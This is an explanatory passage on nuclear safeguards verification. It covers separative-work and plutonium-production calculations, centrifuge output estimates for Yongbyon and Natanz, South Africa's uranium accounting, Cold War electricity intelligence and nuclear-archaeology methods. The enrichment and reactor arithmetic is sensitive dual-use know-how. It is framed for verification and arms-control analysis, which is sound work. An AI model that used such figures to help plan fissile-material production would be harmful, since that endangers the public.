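Volume is the most reliable of the three, because a vessel cannot hold more than its total volume. Yield is the least reliable, because it depends on the ingredients and the skill of the staff, and two identical vessels can have very different yields. To set an upper limit, inspectors can use the best yield reported for the product, though the owner may have achieved far less.

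If the skilled yeast crew, finishing a batch in two and a half days, also filled the vessel to 90 per cent and got 60 kilograms from each cubic metre, each vessel would make 540 kilograms a day. That is 62 per cent more than before with the same equipment, and an inspector would not find any one of the changes remarkable.

A test run would prove that a plant can make at least a certain amount, but it might not show the plant's maximum output, because the owner's staff would run it and an owner with something to hide would want it to go slowly. Strictly speaking, nameplate capacity is therefore a lower limit on what a plant can do. Inspectors can treat it as an upper limit only if they have good reason to believe that the staff were trying to make as much as possible during the test.

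The formula also covers only one step, and most products go through several. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* defines a production unit as the whole combination of equipment needed to make a chemical, which is a better basis for a rate than a single vessel. The slowest step limits the unit's rate. The yeast factory's five vessels can make 1.67 tonnes a day, but if its dryer could handle only 1.5 tonnes a day, the factory could produce at most 450 tonnes of dried yeast in 300 days instead of 500. The owner could still sell the rest wet, however. A slow step lowers the maximum output only if the owner could neither skip that step nor have it done elsewhere.

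### Separative work

Enrichment plants run continuously rather than in batches. A plant's maximum annual output is the number of separative work units (SWU) its centrifuges can do in a year divided by the number needed per kilogram of product. The SWU needed per kilogram depend on the concentrations of uranium-235 in the feed, the product, and the tails, which are the depleted uranium left over.

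The calculation starts with a mass balance. All the uranium that enters as feed leaves as product or tails, and so does all the uranium-235. With F, P and T for the masses of feed, product and tails, and x for the fraction of uranium-235 in each,

F = P + T

F·x_F = P·x_P + T·x_T

Combining the two equations gives the feed needed for each kilogram of product:

F ÷ P = (x_P − x_T) ÷ (x_F − x_T)

The next step is to measure how much separation the plant has done. A kilogram of bomb material takes far more separation work than a kilogram of reactor fuel, so physicists use a value function, V(x), rather than kilograms of product alone. The function assigns a value to a kilogram of uranium at any concentration x. They chose it so that a centrifuge adds the same value in a year whatever the concentration of the uranium it is processing.

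That requirement is enough to determine the function. A single centrifuge separates isotopes only slightly. Suppose it splits a kilogram at concentration x into two halves, one at x + δ and the other at x − δ. The value it adds is

½V(x + δ) + ½V(x − δ) − V(x) ≈ ½δ²V″(x)

where V″ is the second derivative of V. A centrifuge changes the ratio of the two isotopes, x/(1 − x), by a small fixed proportion ε, so δ = εx(1 − x). The added value is therefore ½ε²x²(1 − x)²V″(x). For this to be the same at every concentration, V″(x) has to be proportional to 1/[x²(1 − x)²]. With the constant set to 1, and both V and its slope set to zero at x = ½, integrating twice gives

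V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

The value is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises in both directions. The tails therefore have a value too, although nobody may want to buy them. The separative work is the total value of what leaves the plant minus the value of what entered:

SWU = P·V(x_P) + T·V(x_T) − F·V(x_F)

To find the work in 1 kilogram of 90 per cent uranium, start with natural uranium, which is 0.711 per cent uranium-235, and leave tails at 0.3 per cent. The mass balance gives (0.90 − 0.003) ÷ (0.00711 − 0.003), or about 218 kilograms of feed and 217 of tails. The values per kilogram are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed. Multiplying each by its mass gives

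1.8 + 1,253.8 − 1,062.6 = 193 SWU.

The answer is a small difference between two large numbers, so it is important not to round the masses and values too early.

North Korea claimed a capacity of 8,000 SWU a year for the hall at Yongbyon, or about 4 SWU for each of the hall's roughly 2,000 centrifuges. At 193 SWU per kilogram, the hall could produce 41 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent each year. Hecker (2010) gave a similar figure of up to 40 kilograms in *A Return Trip to North Korea's Yongbyon Nuclear Complex*. The 41 kilograms would contain 37 kilograms of uranium-235, or about one and a half significant quantities. The IAEA defines a significant quantity as the approximate amount of nuclear material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out, and sets it at 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium.

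### The same machines, 41 or 148 kilograms

The officials also told Hecker that the plant was making 3.5 per cent uranium for a power reactor. If North Korea fed that material back into the centrifuges and left tails at 0.711 per cent, each kilogram of 90 per cent uranium would need only 54 SWU.

| | Natural feed, 0.3% tails | 3.5% feed, 0.711% tails |
|---|---|---|
| Feed per kilogram of product | 218 kg | 32 kg |
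| Work per kilogram of product | 193 SWU | 54 SWU |
| Product from 8,000 SWU | 41 kg | 148 kg |
| Feed used in the year | 9.0 tonnes | 4.7 tonnes |

The two answers differ because enriching natural uranium to 3.5 per cent takes 139 of the 193 SWU needed to reach 90 per cent, or 72 per cent of the work. In 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. If the plant loses none of those 7, it has to remove 800 other atoms to reach 3.5 per cent, but only another 192 to reach 90 per cent.

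The 148 kilograms therefore include earlier enrichment work. Making the 4.7 tonnes of feed would take the same 2,000 centrifuges more than two and a half years. Averaged over that period and the final year, output is again 41 kilograms a year. Inspectors who assumed 148 kilograms for every year would overestimate what the centrifuges could produce, unless the 3.5 per cent uranium came from another plant.

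For a sudden attempt to make a bomb, however, the higher rate is the relevant one. A year's output at Yongbyon would be about 1.8 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5 per cent. The centrifuges could in principle enrich this further, to 58 kilograms at 90 per cent, in less than five months.

A second, hidden plant could do part of the enrichment. *Disabling North Korea's Uranium Enrichment Program*, by the Institute for Science and International Security, describes an arrangement in which the 2,000 centrifuges at the declared Yongbyon plant would enrich uranium to 3.5 per cent and 1,000 centrifuges elsewhere would enrich it to weapons grade, producing about 50 kilograms a year. An estimate of capacity at Yongbyon alone would miss the plant that made the weapons-grade uranium.

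The figure of 41 kilograms a year assumes that the waste, or tails, contains 0.3 per cent uranium-235. An owner with plenty of uranium can leave more uranium-235 in the tails, which takes more feed but less separative work. With tails of 0.5 per cent, a kilogram of 90 per cent enriched uranium needs 154 SWU, so the same centrifuges could make 52 kilograms a year, using 22 tonnes of natural uranium instead of 9. To set a ceiling, inspectors therefore have to assume the highest tails concentration that the owner's uranium supply, including any undeclared feed, would allow.

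Real plants also lose some of their separative work. Goldston, Walker and Glaser (2016), in *Timely Verification at Large-scale Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, put the ideal requirement for one significant quantity at about 5,000 SWU from natural uranium and 1,200 SWU from 5 per cent feed. They modelled a large commercial plant that its operator had hurriedly switched to weapons-grade uranium. Its cascades had the wrong shape for high enrichment, so streams of different concentrations mixed and undid some of the separation. The plant made weapons-grade uranium at about half the ideal rate, and got only about a sixth as much from a given stock of 5 per cent uranium. The idealised formula therefore gives a safe upper limit on output, but it can be well above what a plant would actually produce.

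Goldston and his co-authors modeled a commercial plant with a capacity of 4 million SWU a year, 500 times the capacity claimed for Yongbyon. Under ideal conditions, it could make about nine significant quantities a day. Knowing this maximum rate is of little use to inspectors, because the plant would exceed any reasonable limit within hours of being switched to highly enriched uranium. They instead recommended instruments that would continuously measure the enrichment of the gas in the pipes and weigh the cylinders going in and out.

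### Rated and achieved centrifuge performance

All of these figures for Yongbyon are based on 4 SWU per machine, a value that nobody outside North Korea has measured. In *What I found in Yongbyon and Why It Matters*, Hecker (2011) wrote that he inferred it from what the plant's chief process engineer told him. His visit was hurried, and he could not be certain that the centrifuges were running.

Bistline and colleagues, whose model of North Korea's centrifuge parts also needed an output per machine, calculated it from the rotor:

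SWU per year = (v² × L ÷ 33,000) × e

Here v is the speed of the rotor's rim in metres per second, L is the rotor's length in metres and e is its efficiency. A steel rotor can spin faster than an aluminium one without breaking, and because the speed is squared, it can produce much more. Inspectors can estimate the length from the casing, and the rotor's material limits its speed. Efficiency is harder to judge because it depends on how the gas flows inside a sealed machine.

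For P-2 centrifuges with the stronger grade of steel, Bistline and colleagues took a speed of 480 metres per second and an efficiency of 60 per cent as the most likely values. A rotor 1 metre long would then produce 4.2 SWU a year, close to the North Korean claim. But they based these values on what the North Koreans had said, so the match does not independently confirm the claim. They allowed for efficiencies from 25 to 77 per cent, which at the same speed gives 1.7 to 5.4 SWU a year. At those rates, 2,000 machines fed with natural uranium would produce 18 to 56 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent each year.

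The evidence is much better for Iran's first-generation centrifuge, the IR-1, because the IAEA regularly reported how much uranium went in and out of the plant at Natanz. The IR-1 is based on Pakistan's aluminium P-1. Joshua Pollack, an arms control analyst, collected 33 published estimates of the IR-1's output in *IR-1 Estimates Revisited* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010). He separated nominal estimates, which give the machine's theoretical maximum, from estimates of its actual output. The estimates of actual output fell as the evidence improved.

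| Date | Evidence | Estimated actual output, SWU a year |
|---|---|---|
| March 2003 | Official sources | 7–15 |
| September 2003 | Senior Western officials | 2 |
| April–May 2006 | Statements by the head of Iran's atomic energy organisation | 1.4–2.7 |
| September–December 2009 | IAEA reports on Natanz | 0.4–1.5 |
| February 2010 | Multiple sources | 0.5–1.0 |

Pollack thought the first estimates were so high because people compared the IR-1, a 1960s design, with more modern machines. The 2006 estimates used better information, but it still described a plan. Lewis (2006) started from an Iranian official's stated aim of making 30,000 kilograms of enriched uranium a year with 48,000 centrifuges. At 3.64 SWU per kilogram, each machine would have to produce 2.3 SWU a year. This is a design capacity in the treaty's sense, a theoretical output from a plant that did not yet exist. A pseudonymous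 correspondent calculated 1.46 SWU from a statement by the same official.

Estimates of output per centrifuge last fell sharply when analysts divided Natanz's production by the number of machines that had been working. Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010) reported that by February 2010 five sets of estimates largely overlapped between 0.5 and 1.0 SWU, though Pollack added that not everyone involved would agree that the argument was over. Most nominal figures were still between 2 and 3 SWU, so using them to estimate Iran's production would have given a result two to six times too high.

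Performance also varied from month to month. Albright and Walrond (2011), in *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz*, calculated averages from 0.43 to 0.99 SWU a year per centrifuge for different dates between late 2007 and August 2011. Average output peaked in 2010 and had fallen to 0.74 SWU by August 2011, whereas it would have risen steadily if the operators had simply been learning. To make about 150 kilograms of low-enriched uranium a month, Iran needed 5,860 centrifuges in the last year of the period, compared with 4,820 the year before.

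Albright and Walrond could not tell which of several possible causes explained the low output. Some of the machines were almost five years old and may have been wearing out. Iran may not have mastered the precise manufacturing that centrifuges need, and Stuxnet, malware that made centrifuges spin at the wrong speeds, may have shortened the lives of some that it did not destroy. The averages also left out the work in gas that went into dump tanks when a cascade had trouble. Albright and Walrond estimated that this was about a tenth of the total, and including it would raise the best figure from 0.99 to about 1.1 SWU.

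Inspectors also need to multiply the average by the right number of machines. Natanz had around 8,000 centrifuges installed in 2011, but only about 6,000 were in cascades that were enriching uranium, and the averages were for those 6,000. Multiplying 0.74 SWU by all 8,000 would have overestimated the plant's output by about a third.

A later source, Iran Watch's *Beyond the IR-1*, used about 0.8 SWU, based on the performance the IAEA had reported. This is a sensible best estimate but too low for a ceiling, because the machines had already exceeded it. The nominal 2 to 3 SWU would be a safe ceiling, but it is so far above anything Iran achieved at Natanz that it would greatly exaggerate how much could be missing. A better choice is probably the highest average that a large number of machines had sustained, plus a margin for improvement.

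The choice affected negotiations over how many centrifuges Iran could keep. According to the Washington Institute, a US think tank, American officials assumed 0.9 to 1.0 SWU a year for each IR-1, while Iran used 0.66. Making a significant quantity, enough for a bomb, from natural uranium takes 5,000 SWU in the ideal case. With the 5,060 machines under discussion, Iran would need 12 to 13 months by the American figures and 18 months by its own.

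### Plutonium from a reactor

A reactor's plutonium production is easier to estimate because it is closely tied to the heat the reactor gives off. A megawatt-day of heat comes from the fission of roughly a gram of uranium or plutonium. The fissions also release neutrons, and some of these turn uranium-238 in the fuel into plutonium. For a gas-cooled reactor with a graphite core, the rule is

plutonium in grams = thermal power in megawatts × days at full power × 0.9

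Albright (1994), in *North Korean Plutonium Production*, estimated the output of the small reactor at Yongbyon from a thermal power of 25 megawatts. At 0.9 grams of plutonium per megawatt-day, the reactor would make 25 × 365 × 0.9 grams, or about 8.2 kilograms, in a year if it ran at full power every day. Albright thought that it could probably sustain at most 80 per cent of full output, equivalent to 292 days at full power, which gives 6.6 kilograms. *Estimating Potential Tritium and Plutonium Production* (2024) gives a similar figure of up to 6 kilograms a year, or about one weapon's worth.

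The formula requires thermal power. North Korea describes the same reactor as 5 megawatts, which is its electrical output, and using that number would make the estimate five times too low. Estimates of the thermal power ranged from 20 to 30 megawatts, which at an 80 per cent capacity factor gives between 5.3 and 7.9 kilograms of plutonium a year. The factor of 0.9 can also vary by up to 10 per cent with the mix of plutonium isotopes.

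The rule holds only while burn-up, the total heat taken from each tonne of fuel, is low. As burn-up rises, more of the plutonium itself undergoes fission, so less is left for each megawatt-day of heat. The remaining plutonium also becomes less suitable for weapons, and in this type of reactor it stops being weapons-grade at around 800 to 1,000 megawatt-days per tonne. Albright calculated that a much larger reactor that North Korea was building, with a thermal power of about 700 megawatts, could make about 140 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year at 60 per cent of full output. If North Korea left the fuel in for longer to produce electricity, the same amount of heat would yield only about 90 kilograms, or roughly 0.6 grams per megawatt-day.

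Other reactors need different factors. Dreicer, who studied North Korea's small research reactor, noted that an accurate calculation needs details of the fuel, the uranium targets placed in the reactor and how it is operated. Without these details, an analyst can still make an estimate from the power level and the share of the year the reactor operated.

Refuelling can limit a reactor's plutonium output more than its heat output does. North Korea's newer light-water reactor at Yongbyon was designed for 100 megawatts of heat, officials told Hecker in 2010. By the graphite reactor's rule, a full year at that power would produce 33 kilograms of plutonium. But the new reactor's core holds only about 4 tonnes of uranium, compared with about 48 tonnes in the old one, so at full power it would reach in six days the burn-up that the old reactor reaches in a year. Keeping burn-up low enough for weapons-grade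 plutonium would require frequent shutdowns to change the fuel. Open Nuclear Network's *Modeling Plutonium Production in the Experimental Light Water Reactor of North Korea* put the maximum at 20 kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium a year, if workers could change the core very quickly. Satellite images showed shutdowns lasting several weeks, which made a maximum of 15 kilograms a year more realistic.

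Plutonium in used fuel has to be extracted in a separate plant before it can go into a weapon. Albright knew little about the capacity of the extraction plant at Yongbyon, so he assumed that North Korea had built its first production line to handle all the fuel from two of its reactors. That implied about 160 tonnes of fuel a year, enough to process the small reactor's entire core in three and a half months. The method is reasonable when nothing better is available, but it relies on guessing what the owner intended. If North Korea had planned for a reactor nobody knew about, the estimate would have been too low.

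The small reactor could have made 53 kilograms of plutonium between 1986 and the spring of 1994 if it had run at 80 per cent of full output throughout. Albright wrote that few people believed it had. American officials said it had trouble starting up and ran poorly for its first year and a half, so the actual total depended on its operating history.

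## Working out how much the plant actually ran

Utilisation, the share of its capacity that a plant actually used, is usually the least certain term in the calculation. Inspectors can count equipment years after production ends and test or calculate how fast it could work, but a month in which the plant stood idle leaves much less evidence. Without evidence, utilisation could be anything from 0 to 1, and any error in it causes a proportional error in the production estimate. For the small reactor at Yongbyon, every 10 percentage points of utilisation between 1986 and 1994 corresponded to about 6.6 kilograms of plutonium, roughly enough for one weapon.

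Analysts also need to know what a plant was doing while it was switched on. South Africa's pilot enrichment plant, which made the highly enriched uranium (HEU, at least 20 per cent uranium-235) for the country's six nuclear bombs, had a working life of about 15 years. *Highly Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons* (Cochran 1994) splits that time into periods according to what the plant was doing.

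| What the plant was doing | Months |
|---|---|
| Running in part, while construction continued | 27 |
| Running in full, but not yet yielding HEU | 25 |
| Making HEU | 115.5 |
| Making low-enriched uranium for power reactors | 6 |
| Standing idle after an accident | 8 |

Someone who knew only the opening and closing dates, and assumed that the finished plant had made HEU throughout, would have overestimated its production by 57 per cent. The 25 months without HEU are easy to overlook. Uranium passes through an enrichment plant in many small steps, and in this plant uranium-235 took months to build up at the far end. During that time the plant had staff, feed and electricity, and would have looked busy from outside.

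### Fifteen years of South African records

South Africa joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991 and gave the IAEA a list of its nuclear material that October. It had already dismantled its bombs and melted down their uranium, and it did not admit to having built the bombs until March 1993. The IAEA's member states asked the agency to check that the list was complete. For highly enriched uranium, this meant finding out how much the pilot plant had made. Inspectors could not test the plant by running it, because it had closed in February 1990 and workers had since removed the stages that did the highest enrichment.

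The obvious method was a material balance, which compares the uranium-235 fed into the plant with the amount in the product, tails and losses. The two totals did not match. The IAEA's *South Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992) called this an apparent discrepancy and suggested that the plant's accounting might be the cause. The operators had measured their enriched uranium about as well as safeguards would have required, but they had no formal programme for checking measurements of the tails, which the plant's managers thought had little financial value.

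The tails mattered more than the managers thought, because they contained far more uranium-235 than the HEU did. Stumpf (1995), who chaired the committee that dismantled the weapons, explained that nobody had mixed the contents of the tails cylinders or analysed them accurately enough for a later check. Each cylinder typically held five or six layers added at different times, and the tails had varied from 0.2 to 0.6 per cent uranium-235 over the life of the plant. A sample from one layer could therefore be a poor guide to the rest.

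According to Cochran's figures, the plant had left 370,643 kilograms of tails averaging 0.456 ± 0.071 per cent uranium-235 (one standard deviation). The tails therefore contained about 1,690 kilograms of uranium-235, with an uncertainty of 263 kilograms, more than ten significant quantities. Measuring the HEU again, however precisely, would have barely reduced the overall uncertainty.

The IAEA did not publish the size of the discrepancy, so outsiders had to infer it. After press reports about the problem, South African officials said that the uncertainty at two standard deviations, 526 kilograms, was over five times the actual discrepancy. Cochran concluded that the discrepancy was less than 105 kilograms of uranium-235, and probably more than 88 kilograms, since otherwise the officials would have said "six times". He also assumed that South Africa had declared less HEU than the balance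 implied, because an error in the other direction would not have worried anyone. In an earlier draft of the article, *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, Cochran (1993) described the difference as two bombs' worth of material. The difference was well within the measurement error, but inspectors could not use the balance to reassure anyone because that error was equivalent to several bombs' worth of material.

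The team turned to the plant's operating records instead. Safeguards agreements require states to keep records for only five years, but many of South Africa's went back to the mid-1970s. They included registers of feed and product, the plant's operating settings, and notes of when each stage was available. The operators also supplied electricity consumption from 1980 onwards. The records were far too extensive to check in full, so the team tested their overall consistency at random and studied in detail the periods when production had changed.

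One member of the team, an enrichment specialist, used the records to reconstruct the plant's operation over 15 years. He estimated the losses and worked out how much HEU the plant could reasonably have produced. He learned what South Africa had declared only after he had given his figure. He described the work in an interview for *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, a US national laboratory. The transcript gives his name only as Rich.

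Comparing a reconstruction with the declared figure is a much better test if the analyst does not know that figure beforehand. A reconstruction involves hundreds of small judgments, such as how much uranium stuck to the pipes or how well a stage worked after a repair. An analyst who knows the declared figure can, in good faith, keep adjusting these judgments until the answers agree, and then stop looking for mistakes.

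South African staff had written all the records used in the reconstruction, so the team checked whether they were genuine. South Africa let only a few samples of the originals leave the country. PNNL reports that the FBI and agencies in other countries tested these samples, and all of them found that the dates were right. The specialist, who had worked through the papers with a hand calculator, never doubted them, because he had come to recognise the habits of individual operators. A forger would also have had to make the registers, settings and electricity figures agree with each other across years of records.

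In September 1992 the IAEA reported that the records were consistent with each other and with the declared production of enriched uranium. It had found no evidence that the inventory was incomplete, but said that 15 years of data were inherently difficult to evaluate. Early in 1993, US officials were still unsure whether South Africa had declared all its bomb-grade uranium, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Said to Consider Plan to Buy S. Africa Uranium*.

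The team made four more visits. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) reported that the operators' explanations, together with a closer look at particular running periods and shutdowns, had substantially reduced the discrepancy, and that the agency now considered the uranium-235 balance consistent with the feed. It also reported that the amount of HEU the plant could have produced was consistent with the amount declared. The second finding relied heavily on technical reports written while the plant was running, which described chemical losses peculiar to its mixture of gases. An analyst who did not know about those losses would have overestimated the plant's output.

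Outsiders reached similar totals. Cochran used the tails to calculate that the plant could have made HEU containing at most 945 kilograms of uranium-235, equivalent to 1,050 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 per cent. This maximum assumed that all the tails came from making HEU, but the plant had also produced tails while starting up and while making reactor fuel. His final estimate was 735 kilograms at 90 per cent, plus or minus 53 kilograms.

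Two decades later, Albright's *Highly Enriched Uranium Inventories in South Africa* (2015) gave a fuller account. It put total production at about 990 kilograms of HEU with an average enrichment of 68 per cent, equivalent to about 750 kilograms at 90 per cent, which is within Cochran's range. South Africa had stated only about 921 kilograms in 1991. The other 70 or so came from scrap, filters, powders and cold traps, or from new calculations, after the plant had closed. They contained about 30 kilograms of uranium-235, slightly more than a significant quantity and perhaps a third of the discrepancy that Cochran had inferred.

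None of this suggests that South Africa hid anything, but it shows how much uncertainty the word "consistent" can allow. A plant that had handled hundreds of tonnes of uranium could lose a bomb's worth in its own waste. The IAEA and South Africa spent years after 1993 measuring small amounts of HEU in thousands of waste drums. Inspectors who had tried to sample the drums at random told PNNL that the drums were stacked on a hill full of cobras and pythons. The measurements added a little more HEU to the total.

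The check depended on South Africa's help. The government promised access at any time and to any place, and the team went wherever it had a hint that there was something to see. The enrichment specialist thought documents alone would not have been enough. He relied on the plant's former operators, who had learned by experience how it behaved, and on the scientists who had worked on its chemical problems. Without them, he said, the team "would've had no chance". Even so, South Africa withheld the shipping papers for some imported uranium to protect its suppliers, and had no records of the natural and depleted uranium that had gone into the weapons programme.

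The quantity of HEU was also a clue to its purpose. South Africa had a research reactor that used HEU fuel, but a senior member of the team said that nobody would make so much HEU for that reactor alone, and that the IAEA would have had to say so if South Africa had not admitted to the weapons. Cochran estimated that the reactor needed about 3.6 kilograms of uranium-235 a year at the low power it ran at in the 1980s. At that rate, the HEU declared in 1991 would have lasted about 180 years.

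### Electricity and the Urals photograph

An owner who refuses access can keep the operating records secret, but a large plant also needs a power supply, which is harder to hide. In the 1950s the Soviet Union enriched uranium mainly by gaseous diffusion, in which compressors push uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The compressors use a great deal of electricity. Analysts can convert it into separative work with

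SWU per year = average power × hours in a year ÷ electricity needed per SWU

A plant that stops for half the year uses about half the electricity, so its average power use already reflects how much it ran. If analysts can find out how much power the plant used, they do not need to estimate its running time or the number of machines.

The Soviet Union kept electricity in the Urals secret partly for this reason. Lowenhaupt's *The Decryption of a Picture* describes how the CIA got round the censorship. In August 1958 Charles Reeves, an analyst in the agency's Nuclear Energy Division, noticed a photograph in the Soviet magazine *Ogonëk* of the Urals power network's control room, with a wall-sized diagram of power stations, transmission lines and substations. The censor had taped over the names and meters and cropped the picture, but Reeves had once controlled Boston's electricity supply from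 a similar room.

Reeves began with a long panel in one corner, which he recognised as a hydroelectric station near Perm because a Soviet trade journal had published a diagram of its connections. He learned from other publications where its lines went, so he could identify the next panels along. To work out what the symbols meant, he used a British delegation's 1957 visit to two power stations in the region. The delegation had seen five generators at one and eight at the other, and the panels he had matched to them showed five and eight dots. This suggested that each dot was a generator, so Reeves could count the generators at stations no foreigner had seen.

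The most useful power line appeared in a Soviet book celebrating 40 years of electricity in the Urals, not in the picture. The book mentioned a 102-mile line from a power station at Nizhnyaya Tura "to Sverdlovsk". When Reeves measured 102 miles along the railway, he reached Verkh-Neyvinsk, where the Soviet Union had a diffusion plant, instead of the city. He also used more than 100 Soviet publications in all, reports from returned prisoners of war and photographs taken from balloons. In April 1959 he estimated that the diffusion plant received 1,000 megawatts, plus or minus 15 per cent, about half as much as the American plant at Oak Ridge. Photographs taken by a U-2 spy plane that July showed that his figure was only about 10 per cent too high.

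Other CIA analysts had been trying to estimate the plant's electricity consumption by subtracting what ordinary industry and households would use from the total generated in the region. This method has the same weakness as South Africa's uranium balance, because the result is the difference between two large and uncertain numbers. Reeves avoided the problem by tracing the power lines into the plant.

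Estimating the enriched uranium output from the power was much harder. If the plant drew 1,000 megawatts all year and needed 2,500 kilowatt-hours per SWU, it would do 3.5 million SWU, enough for about 18 tonnes of 90 per cent enriched uranium from natural feed. If its compressors and barriers were worse and it needed 4,000 kilowatt-hours per SWU, the same electricity would yield about 11 tonnes. A 10 per cent error in the power estimate would change the result much less.

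Bukharin's *The Cold War Atomic Intelligence Game, 1945–70* uses Russian sources to look back at such estimates. By 1965 US intelligence had reasonably accurate figures for the power going into the Soviet diffusion plants, but it was very uncertain about the plants' efficiency and therefore their output. Better estimates would have required detailed knowledge of the machinery inside, which analysts could not get from satellites or power lines.

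US analysts also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges. A pilot centrifuge plant opened in 1957 at Verkh-Neyvinsk, the site whose power supply Reeves had estimated. The first part of a much larger centrifuge plant was running there by 1962, and the whole of it by 1964. Yet an official US estimate in 1964 argued that the Soviet Union was unlikely to be producing much uranium-235 with centrifuges, because it had such a large diffusion complex. Soviet officials were so anxious to keep their centrifuge work secret that they did not object when an Austrian engineer who had worked on the project went home and patented the design.

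Centrifuges need far less electricity than diffusion. One megawatt, a thousandth of what Reeves estimated for Verkh-Neyvinsk, would run three of the 10,000-machine plants in the National Research Council's comparison. Analysts can therefore use electricity to set an upper limit on production only if they assume the most efficient process the owner could have had, and for a country with centrifuges that limit may be too high to be useful. Inspectors who meter the power of AI chips will face a similar problem in converting electricity into work done.

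The amount of electricity a plant uses also does not show what it is making. Reeves estimated that an unidentified complex at Nizhnyaya Tura used up to 100 megawatts. Analysts used U-2 photographs to classify it as a weapons production and storage site, but Bukharin lists it as an HEU producer until the late 1950s and a warhead assembly plant only after that. In South Africa, electricity records alone could not have separated the months when the pilot plant was making HEU from those when it was still starting up or making reactor fuel.

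The owner of a secret reactor has to hide its heat rather than its electricity use. In 1945, when the Soviet Union was planning its first plutonium complex, the project's scientific director, Igor Kurchatov, worried that steam from cooling towers would reveal the site, especially in winter. He recommended building beside a lake, so that its water could cool the reactor without towers. He pointed out that the area had many lakes of much the same shape, which would make it hard for enemy pilots to navigate by this one.

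### Physical traces

Equipment and waste can also retain evidence of what a plant did, which inspectors can use to test the owner's account, as they did in North Korea in 1992. Christensen, Huber and Jaffke (2013), in *Antineutrino reactor safeguards*, recount that North Korea declared about 90 grams of separated plutonium, which it said it had extracted in a single campaign in 1990 from damaged fuel rods taken out of the Yongbyon reactor the year before. But analysis of samples that IAEA inspectors had taken at the site indicated at least three campaigns, in 1989, 1990 and 1991.

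Laboratories can estimate when plutonium was separated by measuring the proportion of americium-241 in it. Some of the plutonium is plutonium-241, which decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. Separation removes the americium, which then builds up again at a known rate. If specks of plutonium from one building were separated at different times, the plant must have run more than once.

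The inspectors knew that North Korea's account of the plant's operation was wrong, but they could not tell from the samples how much plutonium the country had extracted. The unreported work might have been only a few small experiments. However, the reactor had been shut down for 70 days in 1989, long enough for workers to replace between half and all of its fuel. If they had extracted the plutonium from a large part of that fuel, the total could have been as much as 14 kilograms, more than 150 times the declared amount and enough for at least two bombs.

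Inspectors had two ways to narrow this down. One was to sample the waste from the extraction plant, and in February 1993 the IAEA demanded special inspections to do this. North Korea responded by announcing that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though the United States persuaded it to suspend the decision. The other was to examine the fuel still in the reactor. Radiation measurements would show how much heat each rod had produced, and so whether the rods had been there since 1986 or only since 1989. Inspectors would also need to know where each rod had been, because rods in the middle of a reactor produce more heat than those at the edge. In the spring of 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel very quickly and, apparently, mixed up the rods on purpose. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, said that the agency's ability to settle the question had been "seriously eroded".

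Christensen and colleagues calculated that an antineutrino detector could have shown whether the Yongbyon reactor's core had been replaced, while the fuel was still in place. Reactors release enormous numbers of antineutrinos, and no practical shielding stops them. Their number depends on the reactor's power, and their energies depend on the shares of fission in uranium and plutonium, which change as the fuel ages. Inspectors can therefore use a detector to estimate the fuel's age even if nobody monitored the reactor beforehand. In simulations of the Yongbyon case, two independent ways of using a 5-tonne detector would have revealed a replacement core with very high confidence.

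Parts of the method have worked in practice. At the Rovno nuclear power station, a detector of about one cubic metre measured the reactor's power to within 2.5 per cent of the conventional instruments' readings. But Yongbyon's graphite reactor would have been difficult to assess, because at a given power the error in the plutonium estimate is at least 8.5 times as large for a graphite reactor as for the other types Christensen and colleagues studied. The owner would also have to accept a detector about 20 metres from the core.

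#### Graphite and reprocessing waste

For a reactor that has already closed, inspectors can look at the structure itself. The core of the Yongbyon reactor is made of graphite blocks that stay in place while the fuel comes and goes. Graphite contains traces of other elements, including boron, and neutrons gradually change them. Boron-10 absorbs neutrons very readily, whereas boron-11 hardly absorbs any, so the ratio of the two falls as the reactor runs:

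R = R₀ × e^(−σΦ), and therefore Φ = ln(R₀ ÷ R) ÷ σ

Here R₀ is the ratio of boron-10 to boron-11 in fresh graphite, R is the ratio in the sample, σ measures how readily boron-10 absorbs neutrons, and Φ is the total number of neutrons that have passed through each square centimetre. Fresh graphite has a ratio of about 0.25. For a sample with a ratio of 0.125, σΦ is ln 2, or 0.69. For a sample with a ratio of 0.05, it is ln 5, or 1.61, so the part of the core it came from has received 2.3 times as many neutrons. After a long exposure there is too little boron-10 left to measure, and analysts have to use an element whose isotope ratio changes more slowly.

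The neutrons that changed the isotope ratios in the graphite also turned uranium into plutonium, and the graphite isotope ratio method uses a computer model of the reactor to relate the two changes. The method measures the combined effect of power and running time, so inspectors do not need to know when the reactor ran or how hard. Another advantage is that the graphite is difficult to replace without rebuilding the core. The accuracy depends on how many parts of the core inspectors can sample and how well they know its design. They also need some information about the fuel's burn-up, which affects the plutonium yield.

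The graphite shows how much plutonium the reactor produced over its whole life, but not when. If North Korea had allowed sampling in 1994, inspectors could have subtracted the plutonium still in the used fuel from this total to find how much North Korea had extracted.

Most work in nuclear archaeology, the reconstruction of reactors' histories, has used permanent parts such as graphite or the pressure tubes of heavy-water reactors. Jung, Figueroa and Göttsche (2024), in *Towards inferring reactor operations from high-level waste*, studied the liquid waste left after plutonium extraction. This waste contains dozens of isotopes in proportions that depend on the type of reactor, the burn-up of the fuel and the time since the fuel left the reactor. Their program searches for the reactor histories that would best explain the isotopes.

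Jung and colleagues tested their program on 600 simulated samples from three types of reactor, one of them modelled on Yongbyon's. In 573 cases, or 95.5 per cent, the program recovered the burn-up, age, power density and original enrichment, meaning that each true value lay within the range to which the program assigned 95 per cent probability. It identified the wrong type of reactor only once. However, the samples came from the same mathematical models that the program used to interpret them. The test therefore showed that the calculation can be run in reverse, but not whether the models describe real waste. They also assumed a 10 per cent uncertainty for every isotope ratio, whereas in real measurements the uncertainty would differ between ratios.

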